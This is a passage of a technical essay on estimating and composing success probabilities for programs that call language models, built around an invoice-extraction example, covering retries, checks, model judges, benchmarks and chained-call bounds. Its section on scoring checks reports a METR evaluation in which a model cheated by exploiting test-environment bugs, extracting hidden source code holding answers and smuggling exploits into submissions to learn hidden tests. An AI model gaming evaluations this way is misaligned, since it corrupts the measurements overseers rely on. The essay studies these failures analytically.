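We could give the load a probability distribution. Then f(s) is an average over other people's traffic, even on the fixed-prompt reading, and an estimate from tests at 3 a.m. may be wrong at noon. Or we could treat the load as an unspecified choice with no probability, so a guarantee must hold for every load. If each load leads to a single reply, the guaranteed p for an invoice is 1 if the reply is valid under all loads and 0 otherwise.

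How much the variation matters depends on the postcondition. All 1,000 replies in the experiment gave Richard Feynman's date of birth as May 11, 1918, so the measured success rate is 1 if the postcondition requires only this date. The rate is 0.992 if the reply must continue with "Queens, New York" as the birthplace. It is only 0.078 if the reply must match the most common one word for word, because that reply occurred 78 times.

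Making the arithmetic independent of the load removes this source of variation but slows processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the repeatable software. The result can still change with the hardware or the software version.

### Runs that produce no answer

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs of *extract*, 900 return the right date and amount, 40 return something wrong, 20 are refusals and 40 exceed the time limit. These results give four different values of p, depending on how we count refusals and timeouts.

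| How one counts | p |
|---|---|
| Total correctness: only right answers are successes | 0.90 |
| Partial correctness, if timeouts stop the program but refusals come back as ordinary replies | 0.94 |
| Partial correctness, if timeouts and refusals both stop the program | 0.96 |
| Share of right answers among the runs with an answer | about 0.957 |

Barthe and colleagues use partial correctness, so a program that never terminates satisfies every triple with β = 0. Their proof rule for loops is stricter than the definition because it requires evidence that the loop will probably end within a fixed number of iterations.

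Under partial correctness, p includes runs that never end, so it can be much higher than the share of right answers among finished runs. If 1 run in 1,000 is right, 9 are wrong and 990 never end, p is 0.991, but only 1 in 10 finished runs gives a right answer.

Real callers eventually stop waiting, and how a timeout counts depends on the code around the call. If the code raises an error that stops the program, the run did not terminate successfully, so it isn't a failure under Hoare's proviso. If the code stores an empty result and continues, the program ends in a state that violates the postcondition, which is a failure under both definitions. The same is true of refusals. For paying invoices, total correctness is the better choice, because a supplier whose invoice timed out hasn't been paid.

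The time limit is also part of C. If raising it from one minute to ten turned half of the timeouts into right answers, p under total correctness would rise from 0.90 to 0.92 with the same model.

### What to state along with p

Weng and colleagues write C as M(π(x)), where the program inserts its state x into a prompt template π and the model M answers. Changing the model or the template gives a different C, which may have a different p. A complete statement must include the model version, the template, and settings such as the temperature and time limit. Garby and colleagues' interpreter prints some of this information under its results. In one example, it lists the model as openai/gpt-5.2, the temperature as 1.0 and the time as 06:46 on 10 July.

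The statement also has to specify the inputs. A precise precondition is enough for the worst-case reading. The average reading also requires stating how often each kind of input occurs, or at least where the test inputs came from, because the probability may be different for another mix of inputs.

A triple should make clear whether p is an exact probability, a lower bound or an estimate. A model that succeeds with probability 0.99 satisfies "at least 0.9" but not "exactly 0.9", so only the lower bound lets a programmer substitute a better model without changing the triple. A success rate measured in a test is an estimate, and it needs a confidence interval to show how far off it may be.

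For *extract*, a complete statement might specify one run on each of 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from those the company received in the first half of 2026. It would name the model version and template, and give the temperature as 0 and the time limit as 60 seconds. It would report that 951 runs returned the right date and amount, counting refusals and timeouts as failures, and that 0.951 estimates the average success rate for invoices from that period. If it also listed the rates by language, the Munich office would see the 0.40 before installing the program.

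## Valid outputs, checks and retries

The number p is supposed to be the probability that *extract* returns a valid output, but "valid" could mean three things. It could mean that the company can act on the output, that the output satisfies the written postcondition, or that it passes the check, the run-time procedure that decides whether the program uses the output. On most invoices, all three definitions give the same result.

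An output can satisfy the postcondition and still lead to a mistake. For example, a supplier might send a reminder for an invoice that the company paid last week. *Extract* returns the due date and the amount printed on the reminder, as the postcondition requires. The company then pays €1,840 twice, because the postcondition doesn't require that the amount still be owed.

The check can also give a different result from the postcondition. If it only requires the amount to appear in the invoice text, it accepts a previous balance of €920 as the amount payable. A check that searches the text for "1840" rejects the right amount if the supplier writes "1 840,00" with a space.

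Let us call an output valid if it satisfies the postcondition the user intended, and accepted if it passes the check.

### Postconditions that are too weak

One can use the rule of consequence to weaken the postcondition of any true triple to "true", which excludes nothing. A proof of a triple is therefore no evidence that its postcondition expresses what the user wanted.

This matters more when a language model writes the postcondition. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang et al., 2025) describes a programming problem in which the task is to fill in the missing letters of a string or report that this is impossible. GPT-4o wrote a correct program in 7% of samples, and in 23% it wrote the same wrong program, which reports "impossible" for some strings that have a solution. Of the postconditions GPT-4o wrote for this problem, 73% did not fully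 check the answer "impossible", so they accepted both the correct program and the wrong one. In another problem, the postcondition made the same mistake as the program.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write correct specifications for the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* A good specification should accept the known correct results, about 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong results produced by altering a correct program. Acceptance had to be proved in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Specifications from the best of six models passed for 28% of the problems, and those from the worst passed for 1.2%.

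These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because a specification also fails if nobody finds the proofs. The researchers wrote their own specifications for all 164 problems, and the best model could prove all the correct results for only 50 of them (30%).

### Kinds of check

The kinds of check in common use make different mistakes:

| Check | Invalid outputs it may accept | Valid outputs it may reject |
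|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Any wrong value of the right type, such as 1,480 for 1,840 | A right value in an unexpected format |
| Tests written in code | Whatever the tests don't cover, such as another amount on the same invoice | Outputs that differ from what the programmer had in mind |
| Proof checker | None that violate the stated theorem | True statements for which the model finds no proof |
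| Another model as judge | Plausible mistakes | Right answers that the judge misreads |

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, therefore class proof checkers as "oracles", which never accept a wrong solution. But a valid proof may be of the wrong theorem. Suppose a model writes the code that creates payment entries and proves that, for every date and amount, the entry schedules that amount on that date. If *extract* wrongly returns 1,480, the code schedules 1,480 and the theorem is still true. The company wanted a theorem about the amount on the invoice, which this one doesn't mention.

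A model acting as judge can compare the output with the invoice, so it can check things that are hard to test in code, but its error rate has to be measured. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used eight model judges' verdicts on answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. The verdicts come from a 2025 data set, and newer judges may do better.

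### Two scores that depended on the check

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a change that solves the problem. The change counts as a solution if it passes tests that the model doesn't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that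 weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed on all of these and solved everything else would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models passed flawed tests, apparently because the answers were in their training data. In one problem, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't call for. While working on this problem, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

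The tests also accept changes that the projects would not want. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, reports that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A maintainer can reject working code because it is badly written, so this doesn't mean that half of the passing changes fail to solve the problem. METR also notes that a human developer could have revised the change after the first rejection.

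OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

METR's evaluation of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. METR tries to determine a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.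 The estimate depends on how one scores these runs:

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither, the runs are dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three rows describe the same model. In the first, a valid output must solve the task by permitted means. The second drops the runs that cheated, which gives a success rate conditional on not cheating but left METR without data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. In the last, every accepted output is valid. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

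### The retry formula

A program with a check can try again whenever the check rejects an output. Let c be the probability that one attempt at an invoice gives a valid output. Let a be the share of valid outputs that the check accepts, and let f, the false acceptance rate, be the share of invalid outputs that it accepts. Suppose the attempts are independent, with the same c, a and f each time, and the program returns the first accepted output.

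An attempt is valid and accepted with probability ca, and invalid and accepted with probability (1 − c)f. The probability of acceptance is the sum of the two:

s = ca + (1 − c)f

For the first acceptance to happen on attempt k, the check must have rejected the k − 1 earlier outputs, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). So attempt k returns a valid output with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · ca and an invalid one with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · (1 − c)f. The factor for the earlier rejections is the same in both and cancels:

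P(valid | accepted) = ca / (ca + (1 − c)f)

This doesn't depend on k or on the number of attempts allowed. Retries make the program more likely to return something, but don't make what it returns more trustworthy.

To get the probability that the program returns a valid output within N attempts, we add up the terms for k = 1 to N:

S_N = (ca / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the program produces all N outputs first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random.

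Suppose c = 0.6, a = 0.95 and f = 0.2. Then ca = 0.57 and (1 − c)f = 0.08, so an accepted output is valid with probability 0.57/0.65 = 0.877. The probability that at least one of three attempts is accepted is 1 − 0.35³ = 0.957, so retrying until an output is accepted, up to three attempts, returns a valid output with probability 0.877 · 0.957 = 0.839. For a harder invoice with c = 0.1 and the same check, an accepted output is valid with probability 0.095/0.275 = 0.345.

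| c | Attempts allowed | Returns a valid output | Returns an invalid output | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.570 | 0.080 | 0.350 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.839 | 0.118 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 | No limit | 0.877 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| 0.1 | No limit | 0.345 | 0.655 | 0 |

Leoveanu-Condrei's proposed estimator counts acceptances. With three attempts, it would therefore give about 0.96 for the easier invoice and 0.62 for the harder one, but the program returns a valid output with probability 0.84 and 0.21 respectively. With enough retries, the estimator would give nearly 1 for both.

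Written as odds, the formula shows what a check contributes:

(valid : invalid among accepted outputs) = c/(1 − c) · a/f

Here a/f is 4.75, so passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is valid by 4.75 for every invoice. That is plenty if the model is right more than half the time, but too little if it is right one time in ten. For 99% of accepted outputs to be valid with a = 0.95, f would have to be about 0.014 when c is 0.6, and about 0.001 when c is 0.1.

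False acceptances are also worse than false rejections, because a false acceptance ends the loop and no later attempt can correct it. If f is 0, every accepted output is valid, and a low value of a only means that the program needs more attempts.

Without retries, though, each false rejection loses a valid output. With one attempt, the check in the example lowers the probability of returning a valid output from 0.6 to 0.57. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent solved 32.5% of the problems in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a model judge had to approve the change at a threshold of 0.5.

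### Easy and hard invoices

The formula applies to one invoice with a known c. Across many invoices, retries can help a lot or not at all even if the check is perfect, as with the erratic and the consistent model. Three attempts raise the success rate from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 if every invoice has c = 0.5, but leave it at 0.5 if half the invoices have c = 1 and the other half have c = 0. For a given average c, retries help most when every invoice has the same c.

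Real tasks often vary widely in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If each problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

When the check is imperfect and invoices vary in difficulty, outputs accepted on later attempts are also less likely to be valid. Suppose half the invoices have c = 0.9 and half have c = 0.1, with a = 0.95 and f = 0.2 as before. Most of the easy invoices are accepted on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Of the outputs accepted on the first attempt, 83% are valid, compared with 57% on the second and 40% on the third. For any single invoice, the probability that an accepted output is valid doesn't depend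 on the number of earlier rejections. But a clerk who doesn't know which kind of invoice she has can learn from that number, because an output that took three attempts probably comes from a hard invoice.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted an answer, and had human experts review a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models also reviewed the answers but caught far fewer of the mistakes. Of the answers that took five to eight attempts, one model rejected 24% and the other 13%. A company that used such a model to audit its check would greatly underestimate how often the check accepts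 wrong answers.

So it can be better to give up after some number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, looked for this number on HumanEval. They let models write programs until one passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that had passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. When wrong programs lost points, the best limit was often below ten attempts, even though no points were deducted for the attempts themselves. For some weak models the best limit was zero, which means it was better not to use the model at all.

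In the invoice example, if a wrong payment costs as much as a right one saves, a second attempt is worth making because 57% of the outputs accepted on it are valid. A third is not, because only 40% are. If all invoices had the same c, the ratio of valid to invalid acceptances would be the same on every attempt, so it would be best either to retry until an output is accepted or never to start.

### Dividing attempts among invoices

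ExtensityAI's default of five retries applies to every input. Giving the hardest invoices more attempts can be a poor use of a limited budget, because an extra attempt may add little to their probability of success. With a perfect check, the probability that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is c(1 − c)^k. After three planned attempts, a fourth adds 0.0625 to the probability of success if c is 0.5, about 0.105 if c is 0.25, and less than 0.01 if c is 0.01. After k planned attempts, one more adds most when c is 1/(k + 1).

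*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. This rule is nearly optimal on problems that a model mostly solves. On difficult problem sets, its best version achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement over treating all problems alike.

To do better, you have to know which inputs are solvable. On the hardest problem set, Bae used a related model's past success rates on the same problems to decide which to try next. This raised the share solved from 14% to 27% with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without information about individual problems, the best policy is to try each unsolved problem in turn. A company seldom has past results for a new invoice, so it would usually have to take the unsolved invoices in turn too.

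The improvement also depends on which kind of error the check makes. It persisted when the check rejected 20% of the correct answers, but almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of the wrong ones.

### Weak and strong models

Since the odds of a valid output depend on c, retries can't always make a weak model as good as a strong one. With the check described above, a weak model with c = 0.6 returns a valid output for at most 87.7% of invoices, even with unlimited attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time on the first attempt does better without any check. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases of this on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. Programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

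Iyengar found that the check catches mistakes from some models better than from others. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models' wrong programs are presumably closer to correct ones and fail on fewer inputs.

This result and the finding of Stroebl and colleagues can both hold, because they concern different rates. One is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and the other is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time, 0.1 · 0.31 = 3.1% of its programs would be wrong and pass, which is about 3% of its passing programs. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time, 0.9 · 0.015 = 1.35% of its programs would be wrong and pass, which is about 12% of its passing programs.

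A programmer who replaces the model behind *extract* therefore can't keep the old value of f and has to measure the check again on the new model's outputs. A better model raises c, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. For checks that give a score instead of a verdict, adjusting the threshold partly corrects for this. In Iyengar's comparison of 19 scoring models, 16 accepted wrong answers from the larger of two generators more often than from the smaller one at a fixed threshold. When the threshold was set so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did.

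### Asking several judges

If one judge accepts too many wrong outputs, one remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) combines this with retries to reduce outputs that contradict the text in the prompt, such as 1,480 for an invoice of 1,840. The paper shows that if the votes are independent and each judge accepts fewer than half of the wrong outputs, the majority's false acceptance rate falls exponentially with the number of judges. With f = 0.25, the rate would be 0.156 for three judges and 0.049 for nine.

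Their proof assumes independence twice. Repeated calls with the same input must be independent, and so must the judges' votes on the same output.

To test the predictions, Rautenberg and Schippkus had a small open model find the sixth, seventh or eighth word of a given sentence. The three tasks had success rates of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.59. The measured failure rates matched the formulas over 10,000 runs, and Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude that assuming independence is appropriate at least for simple tasks like these.

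This is reasonable evidence for the repeated calls, because each call starts from the same text with an empty history, so the software draws each reply from the same distribution. But the formulas use a success rate measured separately for each task, and nobody has such a rate for a new invoice. Even for these three tasks, using the average rate of 0.46 gives a 4.6% chance of five wrong answers in a row, while using the separate rates gives 6.4%.

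The experiment simulated the judges' votes with a program that took the correct verdict and reversed it with probability 0.25, separately for each vote. The votes were therefore independent by construction, and the experiment provides no evidence about real judges. A real judge that overlooks the word "previous" in "previous balance €920" may overlook it again if asked again, and another judge may overlook it too.

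In Iyengar's data on real judges, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The vote helps only if it raises a/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to that for wrong ones. Here the ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, so nine calls were no better than one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, this increased the share of questions with a correct final answer by 4.8 percentage points.

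A model can instead score every candidate, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The retry formula no longer applies, because the result depends on how often the top-scoring outputs are valid, which can be more or less often than the average for accepted outputs. On the mathematics problems, a combined score from many judges and scoring models gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the combined score gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% using a single judge call. A company has to try both methods on invoices with known answers to find out which one suits its invoices.

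### Retries with error messages

The retry formula doesn't fit the repair loop that futurisold describes. Because the model sees an error message after each rejection, the attempts aren't independent, and c, a and f can be different each time. With two attempts, the probability of returning a valid output becomes

c1·a1 + (1 − s1) · c2·a2

where the numbers with a 2 apply to second attempts after a rejection.

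If a message states that the date is before the invoice date, the model may reread the invoice and find the right date. But the model may also satisfy the check without improving its answer, as with the confidence scores in the triplet example. If the message states that the amount must appear in the invoice text, the model might replace 1,480 with any other number in the text.

Suppose that the first attempt has c = 0.6, a = 0.95 and f = 0.2, and compare three kinds of second attempt:

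| Second attempt | Accepted within two attempts | Valid and returned | Share of accepted outputs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, with the same numbers | 0.878 | 0.770 | 0.877 |
| The message helps the model read (c rises to 0.8) | 0.930 | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| The message helps the model pass (f rises to 0.8) | 0.962 | 0.770 | 0.800 |

The acceptance rate is highest in the last row, where the outputs are least reliable. A programmer who sees only the `contract_successful` flag would conclude that this kind of message works best.

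In METR's evaluation, Sol obtained such information by itself. In some tasks it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed details of the hidden tests.

Error messages carry less risk when they come from a proof checker. Yang and colleagues gave each model up to three attempts at a proof and passed on the checker's error messages between attempts. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so the messages can only help the model find one, as long as the model can't change the theorem.

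To estimate p for a program with error messages, one has to run the whole loop on invoices with known answers.

### When every attempt fails

The check rejects all three attempts for 4.3% of invoices with c = 0.6 and for 38% of those with c = 0.1. The program must still return something to its caller in these cases. Rautenberg and Schippkus's procedure returns the word FAILURE, while futurisold recommends an empty object.

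When c is 0.6 and the caller can recognize a failure, the outputs it receives are valid with probability 0.877. If failures look like ordinary outputs, the probability drops to 0.839, because the 4.3% of runs that fail are counted among the outputs. For invoices with c = 0.1, it drops from 0.345 to 0.214.

Returning the last rejected output is hardly better, because it is valid with probability c(1 − a)/(1 − s). When c is 0.6, this is 0.03/0.35, or about 0.09.

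For payments, an explicit failure also lets somebody enter the invoice by hand. The accounts department may then care more about never paying a wrong amount than about getting an answer every time, in which case the postcondition should be "date = D and amount = A, or an explicit failure". With c = 0.6, its probability is 0.92 after one attempt, 0.88 after three, and 0.877 without a limit. Retries therefore lower p for this postcondition, although they raise it for the original one. The number of retries to allow depends on whether a wrong payment costs the company more than a clerk's time.

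## Success probability across chained calls

The accounts department wants to know the probability that the invoice pipeline turns an invoice into a correct payment entry and a correct letter. It has a success probability for each of *extract*, *record* and *draft*. Multiplying the three gives a lower bound if each is a worst-case bound. If they are averages over invoices, the product can be too high or too low, sometimes by a lot.

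### The product rule

Hoare's sequence rule joins two steps through a middle condition M, which the first step delivers and the second one needs. The product rule adds probabilities:

from {P} C1 {M} [p] and {M} C2 {Q} [q], infer {P} C1; C2 {Q} [p · q]

The proof needs a definition of running two random steps in a row. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) defines this as running the second step from each state the first can produce and weighting the results by that state's probability.

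Take any starting state that satisfies P. Let μ(t) be the probability that C1 ends in state t, and let g(t) be the probability that C2, started in t, ends in a state that satisfies Q. Then:

Pr(Q) = Σ μ(t) · g(t), over all states t

≥ Σ μ(t) · g(t), over the states t that satisfy M

≥ q · Σ μ(t), over the states t that satisfy M, which is at least q · p

Dropping the states that violate M can only lower the sum. Each remaining g(t) is at least q, and the remaining μ(t) add up to at least p.

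Suppose *extract* has a worst-case bound of 0.95, *record* 0.98 and *draft* 0.97. The product rule gives 0.95 · 0.98 = 0.931 for a correct entry and 0.931 · 0.97 = 0.903 for a correct entry and letter.

The true probability can be higher, because the proof leaves out runs in which a later call corrects an earlier mistake. For example, *extract* fails in 5% of runs. If *record* finds the right fields in the invoice text in half of those runs, the entry is correct with probability 0.931 + 0.025 = 0.956.

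The proof doesn't require the two calls to succeed independently. Suppose *record* always writes a wrong entry when it receives wrong fields. Its success then depends heavily on that of *extract*, but 0.95 · 0.98 is still correct, because 0.98 describes only runs that start from the right fields. Multiplying 0.95 by the share of all runs in which *record* writes a correct entry, which is 0.931, would count the failures of *extract* twice and give 0.884.

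The bound q must hold from every state that satisfies M. Many states satisfy "date = D and amount = A", one for each possible invoice and context. If *record* moves every payment due on a Sunday to the Monday, it fails on all those invoices. Its worst-case bound is then 0, and so is the pipeline's, even though *record* works for invoices due on any other day.

### What the second call may depend on

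The proof also assumes that C2's probability of success depends only on the state t. Garby and colleagues build this assumption into LLMbda, their small language for programs that call models. Its operation `recv` draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far, so earlier replies can influence later ones only through the conversation's text. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its replies.

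Two other operations control what the conversation contains. `clear` empties it, and `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of it, then discards the copy. In one example, a program explains once how to extract British postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses. Without the forks, the conversation would still contain the first address and the model's answer when the model processes the second.

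In the invoice pipeline, *record* could run in the same conversation as *extract*. Its state would then include everything *extract* wrote, and the bound of 0.98 would have to hold for every such text. If the program clears the conversation and passes on only the invoice, the date and the amount, the bound has to cover fewer states. But clearing the conversation doesn't make the two successes independent, because both calls read the same invoice.

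A real call may also depend on things the caller can't see. Suppose a provider runs model version X on half of all days and version Y on the other half, without telling its customers. X always extracts the right fields but never writes a correct entry, and Y does the reverse. The same version handles both calls on any given day, so the pipeline never succeeds. But a customer who tests each call separately over many days finds a success rate of 0.5 for each and multiplies them to predict 0.25 for the pipeline.

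The product rule becomes correct again if the state includes the version. The worst-case bound for each call is then 0, and so is the product. *Raven* (2026), a paper on systems composed of several agents, covers such cases by describing the starting point of each step with a "configuration" that can include the full history and hidden information. It requires a bound after every sequence of successful steps that can occur. This makes the theorem correct, but a customer who doesn't know about the two versions still can't find the right bound.

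Server load is a milder hidden influence of this kind, because two calls made within a second of each other probably run under similar load.

### Multiplying averages

Multiplying average success rates can give the wrong success probability for a chain of calls, even if every draw is independent and nothing is hidden. Suppose half of a company's invoices are easy and half are hard, and we test *extract* and *record* on the same invoices, giving *record* the correct fields.

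| *Extract* succeeds on | *Record* succeeds on | Each call alone | Both calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard half | The easy half | 0.5 | 0 |
| The easy half | The easy half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every invoice with probability 0.5 | Every invoice with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A call can succeed only on the hard half because inputs that are hard for one call can be easy for another. For example, a long invoice with a full table of items may make the total easier for *extract* to find but give *record* too much text to process.

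Let f1(s) and f2(s) be the two calls' probabilities of success on invoice s, and p and q their averages. If the draws are independent for each invoice, the probability that both succeed is the average of f1(s) · f2(s), which equals

p · q + the average of (f1(s) − p) · (f2(s) − q)

The second term is the covariance. It is negative if one call tends to do well on the invoices where the other does badly, positive if both tend to do well on the same invoices, and zero if either call does equally well on all of them. In the table, it is −0.25, 0.25 and 0.

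Suppose, as before, that 95% of invoices are in English and 5% in German, and that *extract* succeeds on 98% of the English ones and 40% of the German ones. Suppose also that *record* succeeds with probability 0.99 on every English invoice and 0.60 on every German one. The overall success rates are 0.951 for *extract* and 0.9705 for *record*, and their product is 0.923. The correct probability that both calls succeed comes from multiplying the rates within each language and then averaging over the languages, which gives 0.95 · 0.98 · 0.99 + 0.05 · 0.40 · 0.60 = 0.934.

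Barthe, Espitau and colleagues give a small program that shows the same effect. It tosses a coin and then draws two values independently, with probabilities that depend on the toss. The values are independent given the result of the toss, but in general not overall, because each one carries information about the toss.

### Fréchet bounds

If we know only the averages, we can still limit the joint rate. Both calls can't succeed on more invoices than either one does, so the joint rate is at most the smaller of p and q. The failures of *extract* make up 1 − p of all invoices and those of *record* 1 − q. Together they cover at most (1 − p) + (1 − q), which leaves at least p + q − 1 for joint success. These are the Fréchet bounds:

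max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p, q)

Neither bound can be improved without more information. The success probability equals the upper bound if the failures overlap as much as possible, and the lower bound if they overlap as little as possible. With p = q = 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, as in the first two rows of the table.

The range is much narrower for reliable calls. If both averages are 0.95, the joint rate lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and the product, 0.9025, is near the bottom of the range. For n calls, the lower bound is the sum of the rates minus n − 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and the upper bound is the smallest rate.

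The bounds assume that both rates refer to the same invoices. If a software supplier measured the 0.98 for *record* on a public collection of clean invoices, that figure doesn't limit how often *record* fails on the company's own invoices.

### The factor that the exact rule needs

Let S1, S2 and S3 be the events that *extract*, *record* and *draft* each do their job. The chain rule of probability gives the exact result without assuming independence:

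P(S1 and S2 and S3) = P(S1) · P(S2 | S1) · P(S3 | S1 and S2)

The second factor is the success rate of *record* on the invoices that *extract* got right, in the states *extract* actually left behind.

Suppose a company tests each call separately on the same 1,000 invoices, giving *record* and *draft* the right inputs. *Extract* succeeds on 950, *record* on 980 and *draft* on 970. For simplicity, assume that each call always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice. *Extract* also fails on half of the 20 invoices on which *record* fails. Among the 950 that remain after *extract*, *record* fails on only 10, so its factor is 940/950 = 0.989 instead of 0.98. Of the 30 invoices on which *draft* fails, 10 have already failed at an earlier call, so its factor is 920/940 = 0.979. The pipeline succeeds on 920 invoices, a rate of 0.92, while multiplying the separate scores gives 0.903.

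Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the chain rule to analyze programs that save the result of one step and use it in the next. They require a bound for each step that holds for every correct history that can lead to it. They warn that an average over standalone inputs need not hold for the states that earlier steps produce.

One of their experiments suggests how much a step's success rate can depend on the rest of the prompt. They gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, so solving the second never required the answer to the first. Averaged over four DeepSeek models, the success rate on the second problem was 36.2% if the prompt contained nothing about the first, 57.2% if it contained the first answer, and 58.3% if it also contained the reasoning. The prompts' instructions also differed, so the first answer may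 not be what helped. But even though the problems were the same, 36.2% would be the wrong factor for the two programs whose prompts included the first answer.

Testing the whole pipeline avoids the problem, since one can count the invoices with both a correct entry and a correct letter. The separate factors are still useful for finding which call to improve.

### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, want to use the chain rule to certify agents that act in the world. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three residents and bring water to any who need it. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's rules. The second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under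 way. The third controls the robot's movements so that it doesn't collide with anyone.

Each layer has an assumption (its precondition) and a guarantee (its postcondition), and each guarantee must imply the next layer's assumption. The probability that the whole system is safe is then the product of the first layer's success rate and the conditional success rates of the other two. The argument for separate layers is that no single layer can do all this work, because the information becomes available at different times. For example, nobody can check at the planning stage whether a resident will step into the corridor.

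This is a good reason to check at several stages, but the chain rule holds for any number of factors, not just three. We could treat *record* and *draft* as one step and get the same overall success probability for the invoice pipeline, though we would no longer see which of the two calls fails more often.

Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can derive the conditional rates analytically for a language model, and that an error of four percentage points in one of them carries directly into the certificate.

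They also discuss systems that use the same model in several layers, where a single weakness can make all the layers fail at once. Multiplying the layers' success rates then gives too low a figure for the system, so the certificate is valid but pessimistic. This is correct if the system needs every layer to succeed. If the layers back each other up instead, assuming independence gives too high a figure. For example, two checks that each miss 10% of wrong payments miss 1% together if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

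### Adding failure probabilities

The logic of Barthe and colleagues from 2016, called aHL, works with failure probabilities and adds them. It writes its triples as

⊢β C : P ⇒ Q

where β is the worst-case bound on the probability that Q fails. The justification for adding is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the failures are related, because overlaps only make the sum too large.

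The sequence rule adds the failure probabilities of two steps:

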